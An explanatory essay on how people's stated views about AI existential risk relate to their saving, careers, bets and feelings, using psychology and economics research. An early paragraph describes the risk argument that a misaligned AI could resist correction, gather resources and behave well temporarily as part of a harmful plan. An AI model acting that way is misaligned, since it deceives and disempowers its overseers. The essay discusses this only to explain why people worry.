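# How stated views about AI risk come apart from behaviour and feeling

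## What does it mean for a view about AI risk to come apart from the person who holds it?

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some researchers, executives and members of the public think it likely enough to worry about, and others dismiss it. In both groups, what people say often doesn't match how they live or what they feel. Psychologists had long studied similar mismatches in ordinary matters such as diet and exercise, and their results give some idea of how much mismatch to expect from anyone.

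The argument for the risk is roughly that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most of what people do, and do it better, without a reliable method for giving them particular values. A system may therefore end up pursuing goals that nobody intended. (Alignment is the field's word for agreement between a system's goals and human values.) A capable system with the wrong goals could often achieve more of them by resisting correction and gathering resources. It might also behave well for a while as part of a harmful longer plan. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes this possibility as core to the most severe AI risks under discussion. If such systems gained enough power, people might be unable to take it back. Sceptics doubt that systems will soon become so capable, or that developers would fail to notice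 and correct one that had the wrong goals.

Ruth, an imaginary engineer, is forty in 2026 and says there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2046. Every month she pays into a pension that she cannot draw until after 2046. She sleeps well, and she works at training AI models. None of this is obviously contradictory, since she also thinks there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe. A listener may still feel that something does not fit, and that complaint could mean any of three things.

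A person's stated view about AI risk could differ from how they behave or what they feel, or the reasons they give for it could differ from what caused them to hold it. Ruth talks as if the danger were serious, but she saves and works as if it were not. On reflection she concludes that the risk is one in five, but her gut belief, what she feels and automatically expects, seems to be that life will go on. When someone asks why she believes in the risk, she recites the argument, though it may not be what convinced her.

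A person can have one of these gaps without the others. Someone might resign and campaign for regulation while feeling calm, or lie awake every night and change nothing. Another person could be as frightened and active as her stated view warrants, but have adopted that view from her friends without questioning it. Sceptics can have the same gaps. A colleague of Ruth's who puts the chance at one in a thousand may still feel uneasy at each new model, or may have settled on his figure because he finds alarm embarrassing.

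A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, so Ruth's credence in a catastrophe by 2046 is 0.2. People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for a P(doom), meaning a stated credence in an AI existential catastrophe. They often give the number without a date or an exact definition. Someone who says 20% may have all future centuries in mind and think the next two decades quite safe, or may count a permanent loss of human control as doom and expect most people to live through it. Some apparent gaps between a person's P(doom) and how they live are probably due only to these differences in date or definition.

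The reasons a person gives for a view may not be what caused it. Deduction, in a broad sense, is reasoning in which the premises produce the conclusion, whether with certainty or with a probability. If Ruth judged each step of the argument and arrived at 20%, she deduced her view. If she absorbed the 20% from colleagues and learnt the argument afterwards to defend it, she rationalised, meaning she found reasons for a conclusion that something else had produced. Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish that a claim be true or a wish to be seen to believe it. Ruth could do this while still weighing the premises, for instance by checking the alarming ones more strictly because her salary would be easier to enjoy if they were false.

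Why someone holds a view and whether the view is true are separate questions, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other. None of this, then, settles whether 20% is the right number. Colleagues pass on true beliefs as well as false ones, and the man who dismisses the risk out of embarrassment may be right to.

### Inferring belief from choice

Ruth's stated belief is what she says she thinks. Her revealed belief is the one that would best explain her choices, given assumptions about what she wants and can do. The revealed belief depends heavily on those assumptions, which is a reason not to treat it as her real belief and dismiss what she says.

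Suppose Ruth is considering leaving her job, at some cost in salary, for research on making AI safe. On a simple model she should move if

p × e × V > c

where p is her credence in catastrophe, e is the chance that her own work would avert a catastrophe otherwise on its way, V is the value she puts on averting it, and c is what the move costs her. An onlooker who sees her resign learns that the left side exceeds the right. That is one inequality with four unknowns in it.

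Two of her colleagues show how little we can infer from this about a person's credence. Daniel's credence in catastrophe is 2%, and he thinks his work would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference. Ines's credence is 40%, but she puts her own chance of making the difference at 1 in 20,000. For both, p times e is 2 in 100,000. If each values averting the catastrophe at 100,000 times the cost of moving, the expected gain is twice the cost, and both resign, even though Ines thinks the catastrophe is twenty times as likely as Daniel does.

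Inferring people's credences from their resignations works no better. At the same ratio of value to cost, an onlooker who assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference will infer a credence above 1%, while one who assumes a 1 in 20,000 chance will infer a credence above 20%. Staying is just as hard to interpret. Ruth, at 20%, would rightly stay if she put her chance of making the difference at 1 in 50,000, because the expected gain would then be less than half the cost. She would stay because she thought she had little influence, even though her credence was still 20%.

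The model also depends on people weighing things up in the first place. Many employers enrol their staff in a pension automatically, and Ruth may never have decided anything about hers. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, a review of the psychological research, Conner and Norman (2025) list habits, social norms and people's confidence in their own ability among the influences on behaviour. They also report that health intentions predict behaviour less well among people in more deprived circumstances, and suggest as a possible reason that the same goal is harder to reach with less time and fewer resources. It would be a mistake to read those people's behaviour as a lack of conviction.

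It is also not obvious that behaviour is better evidence of what someone thinks than their words when the two conflict. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), a survey study of American attitudes, points to the "privacy paradox": people report serious concern about their privacy online but do little to protect it. It also observes that large numbers of people vote for recycling mandates when few had recycled voluntarily. These voters may be sincere, because a person can want a rule that binds everybody and see little point in acting alone. This seems an especially natural position on AI, where one engineer's resignation may change very little.

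### How large the gap ordinarily is

To judge whether Ruth is unusual, we need to know how closely people's behaviour generally follows their views. The best evidence comes from experiments, because in a survey the behaviour may have shaped the view. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a comparison group, then measured both groups' behaviour. The treatments shifted intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, a little over half as much, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention and about 64% on behaviour.

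Even this may overstate the effect of intentions on behaviour. Conner and Norman report that Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (d = 0.07), and behaviour still changed by 0.20. Some of the effect on behaviour therefore seems not to depend on intentions. However, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of .57 between the two effects, as one would expect if intentions do matter. Results vary across later meta-analyses. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intention changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15, while in 25 experiments on activity and healthy eating the changes were 0.64 and 0.41.

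Studies without an intervention give similar results. Across 465 tests in Conner and Norman's review, the average correlation between intending to do something and later doing it was .42. For attitudes, meaning how good or bad a person thinks the behaviour is, it was .30 across 426 tests. Squaring these correlations suggests that intentions account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour between people, and attitudes for about 9%. The correlations fall to .22 and .14 when researchers allow for what people were already doing.

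A credence in catastrophe is further from action than an intention or an attitude. An intention is to do a particular act, and an attitude is at least an evaluation of one, but someone whose credence is "20% by 2046" still has to work out what, if anything, to do about it. We should probably expect a looser fit between credence and conduct than the figures for intentions and attitudes show, even in someone entirely sincere. How settled the view is also matters. In one study that the review describes, intentions correlated with behaviour at .60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and at .27 among those whose intentions shifted. Someone who revises their P(doom) with every product launch is therefore unlikely to organise their life around it.

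There is tentative evidence in the same literature that the missing feeling and the missing action are linked. Researchers sometimes distinguish judging a behaviour harmful or healthy from judging it pleasant or unpleasant. In one meta-analysis, the first kind of judgement correlated with behaviour at .19 and the second at .30. This may not carry over to AI, but if it does, Ruth's sound sleep could partly explain her unchanged habits.

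Professors of ethics, whose job includes working out how people ought to behave, seem to behave about as well as other philosophers. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the two groups on 17 measures, including voting records, replies to student emails, unpaid conference fees and missing library books. They counted lapses from the relevant norm in 20.8% of their observations of ethicists and 21.1% of those of other philosophers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. Some of the norms are debatable, and a count of library books and conference fees could miss the parts of life in which ethicists excel, as the two researchers concede. But later surveys by other researchers, of professors in German-speaking countries and mainland China, also found that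 ethicists behaved much like their colleagues on most issues.

The results on meat are the most useful for thinking about Ruth, because on this question the ethicists' opinions did differ from those of other professors. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) surveyed 573 professors. In it, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields, and these differences were too small to be statistically clear. The ethicists' opinions were still related to what they reported eating. Among those who called meat-eating bad, 27% had eaten it at that meal, compared with 52% of the ethicists who did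 not. Ethicists were also the most likely of the three groups to report eating no mammal meat at all.

Schwitzgebel and Rust had set out beforehand what different theories would predict. If professional reflection is mostly rationalisation, with attitudes drifting to match conduct, then ethicists' attitudes should fit their conduct more closely than other professors' do. The study did not find this pattern. Ethicists' views matched their behaviour more closely than other groups' on voting but less closely on charity, and the pooled correlation was .20 for ethicists, .24 for other philosophers and .16 for everyone else. This is evidence against the idea that ethicists systematically adjust their principles to suit their habits. Many of them may instead have reached a conclusion by argument and then largely failed to act on it, which is also one way of describing Ruth.

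Arguments can nevertheless change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 university students to classes on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving, and obtained campus food receipts for 495 of them. Among students in the meat classes, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. Among the others it stayed at 52%. A follow-up by the same team, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), found a fall from 51% to 42%, while the proportion of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The follow-up had receipts from only 113 of the students taught, and its comparison group was not randomised, so the 2020 result is stronger evidence. Both studies tested arguments for an easy, specific act that students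 had a new chance to perform at each meal, whereas accepting a 20% risk of AI catastrophe does not imply any act so definite.

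## Do people who expect an AI catastrophe live as if they did?

We can be more definite about saving for old age, because economists have a standard account of how much a person should save when they may not live to spend it. It is also the example critics usually choose. They ask why people who really think AI will kill everyone are paying into a pension.

### What a sincere believer would save

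Suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone, so that money set aside for later years would be useless. Suppose also that it has a constant hazard rate h, the chance per year that it happens given that it has not happened yet. A person who spreads her spending so as to get the most out of her expected lifetime will then want it to grow each year at the rate

(r − ρ − h) / γ

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, and ρ is her impatience, the rate at which she discounts enjoyment simply because it comes later. γ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to her as she spends more. If γ is 2, spending 1% more makes a further pound worth about 2% less to her.

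The formula comes from considering whether she should move a pound of spending from this year to next. The pound earns r, but she discounts next year by ρ and there is a chance h that she won't be alive to spend it. If r is larger than ρ + h, the move is worthwhile at first, but every pound she moves makes next year richer and this year poorer, which lowers the value of moving another. She stops when γ times the growth in her spending equals r − ρ − h. Without h, this is a rearrangement of the Ramsey rule, a textbook result about interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the rule in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to work out how expectations about AI should affect interest rates, and they also treat existential risk as extra impatience.

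The figures below are illustrative and assume that r is 4%, ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and the danger lasts twenty years. A credence p over twenty years corresponds to a hazard rate of −ln(1 − p)/20. The last column also assumes a forty-year-old who has savings worth five years' pay, earns the same amount every year until 65, expects no state pension and would live to 90 without a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe within 20 years | Hazard rate per year | Planned growth in spending per year | Planned spending in year 20, if today's is 100 | Share of pay saved now |
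|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 135 | 27% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 128 | 24% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 121 | 21% |
| 50% | 3.5% | −0.2% | 95 | 8% |
| 95% | 15% | −6% | 30 | none (spends 81% more than her pay) |

A credence of 10% barely changes how much she saves, and at Ruth's 20% she still saves about a fifth of her pay. An onlooker could hardly detect the difference, since savings vary by more than that among people who never think about AI. At 50% the change is large, and at 95% she stops saving and starts spending her savings.

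Other values of γ would change these numbers considerably. Economists usually choose values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5, according to Chow and colleagues. With γ at 5, the person who is 95% sure of catastrophe plans to cut her spending by only 2.4% a year, because she dislikes the prospect of a poor old age so much that she guards against even a small chance of it. With γ at 0.5, she plans to cut it by 24% a year.

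People are also much more impatient than the illustration assumes. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, though estimates vary widely with the setting. Models of whole economies typically use about 5%. A 10% credence in catastrophe adds half a percentage point to either rate. If the experiments are even roughly right, ordinary impatience affects most people's saving far more than any moderate belief about AI could.

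Employer matching also makes pension contributions harder to interpret. If Ruth's employer matches her contributions pound for pound, the match alone offsets a 50% chance that she never draws the money. She could think the world has an even chance of ending before she retires and still have a good reason to contribute up to the matching limit.

People who take AI seriously also have to plan for futures without a catastrophe. Chow and colleagues consider AI that does what people want and makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Anyone who expects a share of that growth expects to be rich later whatever she does now, so she has reason to spend sooner. This effect could be stronger than that of near-certain extinction. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, Chow and colleagues calculate that interest rates would have to reach 31% before people were content to wait for such growth instead of borrowing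 against it. A 95% chance of extinction within twenty years adds only 15 percentage points to the interest rate.

Someone who expects to lose her job to AI has a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to replace human labour and may change their saving and investment years before it does. In a discussion of the paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, its author explains that households save more and consume less in the short term. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) describes an economy in which total consumption jumps but the ordinary household's share of it drops, because much of AI is privately owned and households cannot buy into it. These households have a reason to hold the AI stocks they can buy.

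If Ruth thinks she might be unemployed in many of the 80% of futures in which people survive, she may sensibly save more than a colleague who never thinks about AI. So we can't say whether sincere belief should make people with moderate credences save more or less. The test is of some use only for people who think catastrophe is very likely and fairly near.

### What worried people report about their pensions

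Some people who expect an AI catastrophe say they have stopped saving. For *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic, Wong (2025) spoke to Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI. Soares puts no money into his retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a reason that sounds similar. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on a pension, assuming people are still here.

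Soares's reason concerns h. He thinks extinction is so likely on the present course that an empty retirement account is roughly what the formula predicts for him. Hendrycks is talking mainly about a world in which nobody needs a pension, and he could give the same reason if he thought AI was perfectly safe. Elon Musk gives a similar reason. He expects AI to create so much abundance that savings will not matter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. The economics columnist Allison Schrager, who describes herself as an AI optimist, replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics, and she has put her own money into an index fund. An empty pension account is therefore poor evidence of a belief in doom unless its owner also explains why it is empty.

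Few people seem ready to act on Musk's advice. When Business Insider asked readers of a newsletter whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving, about 200 replied, and 6% said they would let AI take care of their retirement, according to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*. The question was about abundance and respondents chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of what people who fear extinction do.

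The evidence about staff at AI safety organisations is mostly hearsay. A man who works on AI policy in London recalled online a party in 2022 where an alignment researcher told him that none of the researcher's colleagues took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The policy worker, who later put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, spent the next few weeks wondering whether to pay less into his own pension. Some people who replied to him were still contributing to theirs. One of them pointed out that American retirement accounts make sense even for a pessimist, because the owner can often withdraw the money early, and because it is less likely to be taken by creditors or counted in means tests. Another person who replied regretted every payment they had made, after a week of impressive AI releases convinced them that the slower scenarios were less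 likely.

A writer for the magazine The Point describes a friend who was thinking of giving up saving for retirement, although he put the chance of extinction in the next decade at only about 10%. On the illustrative numbers, that chance should lower the planned growth of his spending from 1.5% a year to about 1%, which is no reason to stop saving. He also thought unemployment was possible, which would be a reason to save more. If he stopped saving, he would be reacting more strongly than his stated view justified, whereas critics complain that people react too little. He may have had a higher number in mind than the one he gave, or he may have found it hard to care about a pension while thinking about extinction.

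This evidence is very thin. Soares and Hendrycks run organisations that exist to warn about AI, so a journalist writing about alarm had good reason to seek them out. The people on the forum volunteered their stories, and someone who fears catastrophe but keeps paying into a pension without much thought has no story to tell. Nobody checked any of these stories. We can conclude that some people who say they expect catastrophe have changed their saving habits, or say they have, but we don't know what fraction of all such people they make up.

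### The professor who changed the subject

The best-known anecdote on the other side comes from the psychologist Paul Bloom. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes his account at length. At a festival, Bloom heard a computer science professor announce, to laughter from the audience, a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct in ten years or so. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided answering. Bloom thought this was fair enough, but guessed that part of the reason was that the professor did not want to admit that his views had no effect at all on how he lived.

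A 99% chance of extinction within ten years means a hazard rate of about 46% a year. On the illustrative numbers, the professor should plan for his spending to fall by roughly a fifth every year, starting from a very high level. If he was building up a college fund, he was acting very differently from what his stated view implies, under any plausible value of γ. But Bloom never learnt whether there was a college fund. He saw only that the professor changed the subject, which people often do when a stranger asks about their money.

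Several replies try to explain how someone could sincerely expect an AI catastrophe and still save for the future. One uses a rule from card games, that a losing player should play as if the cards he needs will come, because his choices make no difference if they don't. By the same reasoning, if there is a 95% chance that everyone dies, a person should plan for the 5% chance that they live, because then they will want their savings.

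This reply has some merit, but the formula already accounts for it. The saver in the table gives no weight to money in futures where she is dead. She still cuts her saving drastically when the chance of catastrophe is 95%, because a pound saved brings enjoyment in only one future out of twenty, while a pound spent now brings it in all of them. With γ at 2, her planned spending in old age relative to today's shrinks in proportion to the square root of her chance of surviving, so at 5% it is between a fifth and a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The card player differs from her because a lost game is worth nothing to him, even if he enjoyed playing it, whereas the years before a catastrophe are worth something to the people who live through them. The reply is more persuasive about work to prevent the catastrophe, which helps only if the catastrophe can still be prevented. It justifies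 saving some money in case of survival, but not a normal pension for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

*You can't really bet on doom* argues that social norms explain most of the normal economic behaviour of people with abnormal expectations. Society gives everyone a plan for a world in which nothing goes wrong: get a degree and a well-paid job, buy a house, save. It gives no plan for a world that may end in 2035, so believers who want one have to invent it while very unsure what form the end would take. A slow loss of human control during an economic boom calls for different preparations from a sudden pandemic. This explanation seems right to me for most people, and it fits the results on habits and norms in ordinary behaviour that Conner and Norman collected. It works less well for the professor, because spending more requires very little planning.

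Looking strange is also a disadvantage, particularly for people trying to persuade others. *You can't really bet on doom* describes an imaginary sceptical official who asks a believer whether he saves for retirement. The believer replies proudly that he has cashed in his pension and spent it on a debauched farewell tour and a bunker full of weapons and tinned food. The official backs away. Had the believer said he was still saving, the official would have called him insincere, so either answer would have lost the argument.

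This is a fair complaint about how people use the question, but fear of looking strange explains why people don't build bunkers better than it explains why they keep paying into pensions. Nobody except perhaps his wife or accountant would notice if the professor stopped paying into his retirement account. That fear may better explain why he would not discuss the matter with a psychologist he had just met. Even the writer of the post, who finds the sceptics' argument frustrating, thinks the professor should have had an answer ready. People who say a catastrophe is very likely are more convincing if they have at least thought about what that means for their own lives.

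### People who expected to die for other reasons

*You can't really bet on doom* compares people who think that AI may kill them with people who learn that they are dying. According to the paper, a fatal diagnosis has surprisingly little effect on how people handle money, apart from medical costs and moderate effects on donations, investment and the running down of savings. If so, we should not expect much financial change from people who merely think that AI may kill them.

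Several studies that Chow and colleagues collect suggest that how long people expect to live does affect how much they save. Economists found that the arrival of a new AIDS treatment in Malawi, which greatly raised life expectancy, led people to save more and spend more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers gave them accurate information. In the United States, people who learnt early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around sixty, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learnt later.

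These findings need not conflict with the claim about terminal patients. Someone with six months to live is often old and ill, with little time or energy to change anything. The Huntington's gene carriers were young and had most of their plans still to make. In that respect, a forty-year-old who thinks AI will probably kill her within twenty years is more like the carriers, and their example suggests that people can act on a distant, invisible danger when they are convinced of it. But a genetic test is far more conclusive than any argument about AI, so we should expect people to respond less strongly to the argument.

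Growiec and Prettner's model shows another weakness in the comparison with terminal patients. Let m be a person's own risk of death per year and M the yearly risk of human extinction. Someone who cares only about her own spending discounts the future by roughly m + M, so the two risks count equally. A family that cares about its descendants discounts by roughly m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If births just replace deaths, m and b cancel out and only M remains, because people have a reason to save for descendants who outlive them, but extinction would leave no descendants to save for.

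A dying mother may leave her savings alone because she wants her children to have them. A mother who expects AI to kill her children too does not have that reason. Any thrift among dying people therefore only partly excuses thrift among people who expect extinction, and it is harder to explain why someone who expects extinction would keep building up an inheritance than why a cancer patient would.

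The fear of nuclear war is a closer parallel, since a nuclear war could also have killed the heirs. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not, and by 1989 the figure had fallen to 29%. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Chow and colleagues describe this association the other way round, apparently by mistake. Slemrod's earlier study of the country as a whole, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, found that the threat had a large effect on the rate of private saving, though he did not regard his tests as conclusive.

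A survey cannot show that the fear caused the lower saving. People who struggle with money may be more fearful in general, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they measured. Still, these were ordinary households with no reputation for predicting catastrophe to protect, and the evidence suggests that some people do live a little as if they expected the world to end. American households as a whole still saved through the 1980s, as we would expect if most of them thought a war was survivable or kept to their habits anyway.

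Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the research institute RAND in the late 1950s, when its strategists were working on nuclear war. According to a profile on the American history website Bunk, he wrote that he and his colleagues believed they were working to save the world, but that he doubted their success so much that he did not pay into the institute's "extremely generous" retirement plan. People often say that RAND's staff in general neglected their pensions because they were sure a war was coming, but Ellsberg's recollection only covers his own choice. He was also in his late twenties, an age when many people neglect their pensions anyway. Still, if his memory is right, he is a clear example of someone whose finances matched an alarming belief, though some of his colleagues may have shared that belief and kept paying into the plan.

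### Careers, children and protest

Changing career is a harder test than changing a pension contribution, and some people pass it. The friend in The Point had studied physics and mathematics, then trained in medicine to help people. He dropped out of his medical degree to do research on pandemics and AI, and moved to Berkeley. At a credence of 10%, this career change makes more sense than giving up his pension. If he thought his work had even a small chance of averting a catastrophe, and cared about other people as much as his earlier choices suggest, then the move would easily be justified by the inequality applied to Ruth's decision about her job.

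Growiec and Prettner think that believing extinction is likely can instead weaken the incentive to prevent it, which is the paradox in their title. Safety research is an investment that may take many years to produce benefits. A person who comes to believe that extinction is likely discounts those later years more heavily, so she has less reason to invest in anything, including preventing extinction. The effect is probably real for someone who cares mostly about her own remaining years, and for slow projects that would leave much of the danger in place. But when the work would remove the danger itself, a higher credence also raises the benefit of succeeding, which is why Ruth's p appears on the side of the inequality that favours action. Because these two effects oppose each other, even the direction of the incentive is open to argument, and it would be rash to read someone's inaction as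 disbelief.

*You can't really bet on doom* suggests that many prominent people who expect doom act consistently in at least this respect, since they give much of their time and money to preventing it. Its writer acknowledges a selection effect, in that we hear about these people because they have devoted their lives to the cause. There might be far more people we don't hear about who hold the same view and do nothing about it.

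In September 2025, a few people went further and held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, demanding that the companies stop racing to build more powerful AI. People would find it hard to go without food for days over a cause they did not take seriously, although a wish for attention or for the company of other activists may play some part. Like Daniel's and Ines's resignations, a hunger strike shows that someone thinks the cause is worth a large personal sacrifice, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. So few people have done it that we can learn almost nothing from it about worried people in general.

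There is even less evidence about the decision to have children, and it is less clear what a sincere believer ought to do. A pension is worthless if the world ends before its owner retires, but a happy childhood is worth having even if the child never reaches adulthood. Some parents would still think it cruel to bring a child into such a world. *You can't really bet on doom* mentions its writer's newborn son. The writer is worried about catastrophe but not convinced that it will happen, and he jokes about having to explain on the boy's eighteenth birthday that there is no present because he had not expected them both to last so long. Having a child is consistent with his view, because at moderate credences in catastrophe the most likely outcome is still that the child grows up.

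Some critics argue that anyone who believed AI companies were about to kill everyone would resort to violence, so people who say this but remain peaceful must not believe it. In April 2026 a man attacked the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a Molotov cocktail, which got no further than a gate. According to the blog post *On AI Doom*, he was carrying documents that described the leading AI companies as driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. One attacker who apparently believed this does not show that everyone else who says it is pretending. Even if he was right about the danger, the attack could not have achieved what he wanted. People who fear AI usually say the danger comes from several companies and countries racing to build the same technology, so the race would go on without any one executive, and his company would appoint a successor. Violence would also discredit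 the people calling for regulation and make governments less willing to listen to them. In Ruth's inequality, the chance e of averting the catastrophe would be about zero, or the act would make things worse, so violence would not be justified however confident someone was that catastrophe was coming. Most people also think it is wrong to try to kill someone, and they still think so when they become convinced that the world is in danger.

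## Can bets and market prices show what people believe about AI?

A bet looks like a better test of belief than a pension, partly because people choose to bet but pay into pensions out of habit. The economist Bryan Caplan, who is known for betting publicly on his predictions, has offered to bet with people who expect AI to end the world. Tyler Cowen, his colleague at George Mason University, asks why such people don't act on their belief in financial markets. They could short the market, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, or buy investments that gain value when prices swing violently. Both economists suspect that people who neither bet nor trade on their belief are less sure than they sound.

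### Paying the pessimist first

Suppose Ruth bets a sceptical colleague £100 at even odds that AI will have killed everyone by 2046. She can only lose money, because nobody will be alive to pay her if she is right. She should therefore refuse the bet even if she is 99% sure of extinction, and her colleague could safely offer it even if he privately agreed with her. A prediction market would have the same problem, because a contract that pays £1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to any buyer. Its price would stay near zero whatever the traders believed.

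Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay at the start. The pessimist can spend the money while the world lasts, and pays back a larger sum if people are still here on an agreed date. In January 2017, Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers to warn of extinction from AI. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human values ends the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

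Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, because 1.055 multiplied by itself 13 times is about 2. To see what Yudkowsky's acceptance might show, suppose that, leaving AI aside, he values money 3% less for each year he has to wait for it. If p is his credence that AI will end the world before 2030, he gains from the bet when

100 > (1 − p) × 200 / 1.03¹³

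The last term, 1.03¹³, is about 1.47, so he should accept if p is above roughly 27%. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to him however much he has, which is reasonable for so small a sum, and that he will certainly pay if he loses. If he thought there was a one in five chance that nobody would collect the debt, the threshold would fall to 8%. The threshold also depends heavily on how much he discounts future money. At a discount of 1% a year it is 43%, and at 5.5% or more he should take the money even if he thinks AI poses no risk.

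A more basic problem is that a bank loan could be a better deal for Yudkowsky than Caplan's bet, however likely he thought the end of the world was. If he could borrow $100 at 3% after inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030, and he would not have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. The economist Scott Sumner made this point in a comment on Caplan's announcement, asking how the bet differed from any other loan. The bet makes financial sense only for someone who cannot borrow at less than 5.5%, and that person might accept it just for the cheap credit.

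Caplan's side of the bet is also weak evidence of what he believes about AI. Extinction would wipe out his savings too, so the bet beats saving at 3% whatever he thinks about AI, provided that Yudkowsky pays. Caplan said he regarded it primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. We know he thinks Yudkowsky's scenario very unlikely because he says so, and his $100 adds little to that evidence.

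Yudkowsky's explanation makes the bet even weaker evidence of what he believes. He wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go-playing program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. So he asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, to use Caplan's good luck and his own bad luck. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability. With only $100 at stake, a joke or some publicity for the cause would be reason enough to make the bet.

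Nine years later, Caplan found a second taker, Greg Colburn (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026). Caplan paid him $250, and Colburn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Since the money doubles in less than four years, the real interest rate is at least 19%. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Colburn should accept only if he puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above about 44%. Although only $250 was involved, this is better evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's acceptance was, because fewer people need money badly enough to borrow on such terms.

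Caplan also says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, though he thinks anyone who took such pessimism seriously obviously would. He has a point about someone 95% sure of catastrophe within twenty years, since in the earlier calculation about saving, that person spent far more than she earned. But Ruth's 20% by 2046 works out to about a 13% chance over 13 years. She can sincerely believe that and still be right to turn down Caplan's 2017 terms at a 3% discount rate, and she has even more reason to turn down his 2026 terms.

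Even a confident pessimist has to worry about timing. Someone who bet Caplan that the catastrophe would come by 2030 would still have to repay him if it came and killed them in 2032. Heavy borrowing has the same drawback, and banks rarely lend large sums to people without the income or property to repay them.

One way to avoid these difficulties is to bet on something both people would live to see. Caplan has such a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044, with Caplan as the judge. Karnofsky expects AI to have dramatic effects but is undecided about whether they will be good or bad, and he can win either way. This makes the bet much easier to settle than one on extinction, but also very weak evidence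 of how much danger he thinks we are in.

### Money before and after the last day

The best field test of belief that the world will soon end concerned religion. Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, predicted that the end would come on 21 May 2011. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered prizes to members of a group that expected the end that day, varying the amounts payable before and after it. The researchers believe this was the first study to measure religious beliefs with real money at stake.

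Suppose, with invented figures, that a believer can have $10 today or $200 in four weeks, after the predicted end. If he takes the $10 and cares only about the money, he must put his chance of being around to enjoy the $200 below 5%. Hardly anyone is impatient enough for a four-week wait to explain the choice, but he might doubt that the researchers would come back and pay. Comparing him with equally devout people who do not expect the end on that date helps to rule this out, because they have the same reason for doubt. The researchers reportedly used Seventh-day Adventists as the comparison group. Nearly all of Camping's followers reportedly chose a small sum before the date over a far larger one after it, while the Adventists were generally willing to wait.

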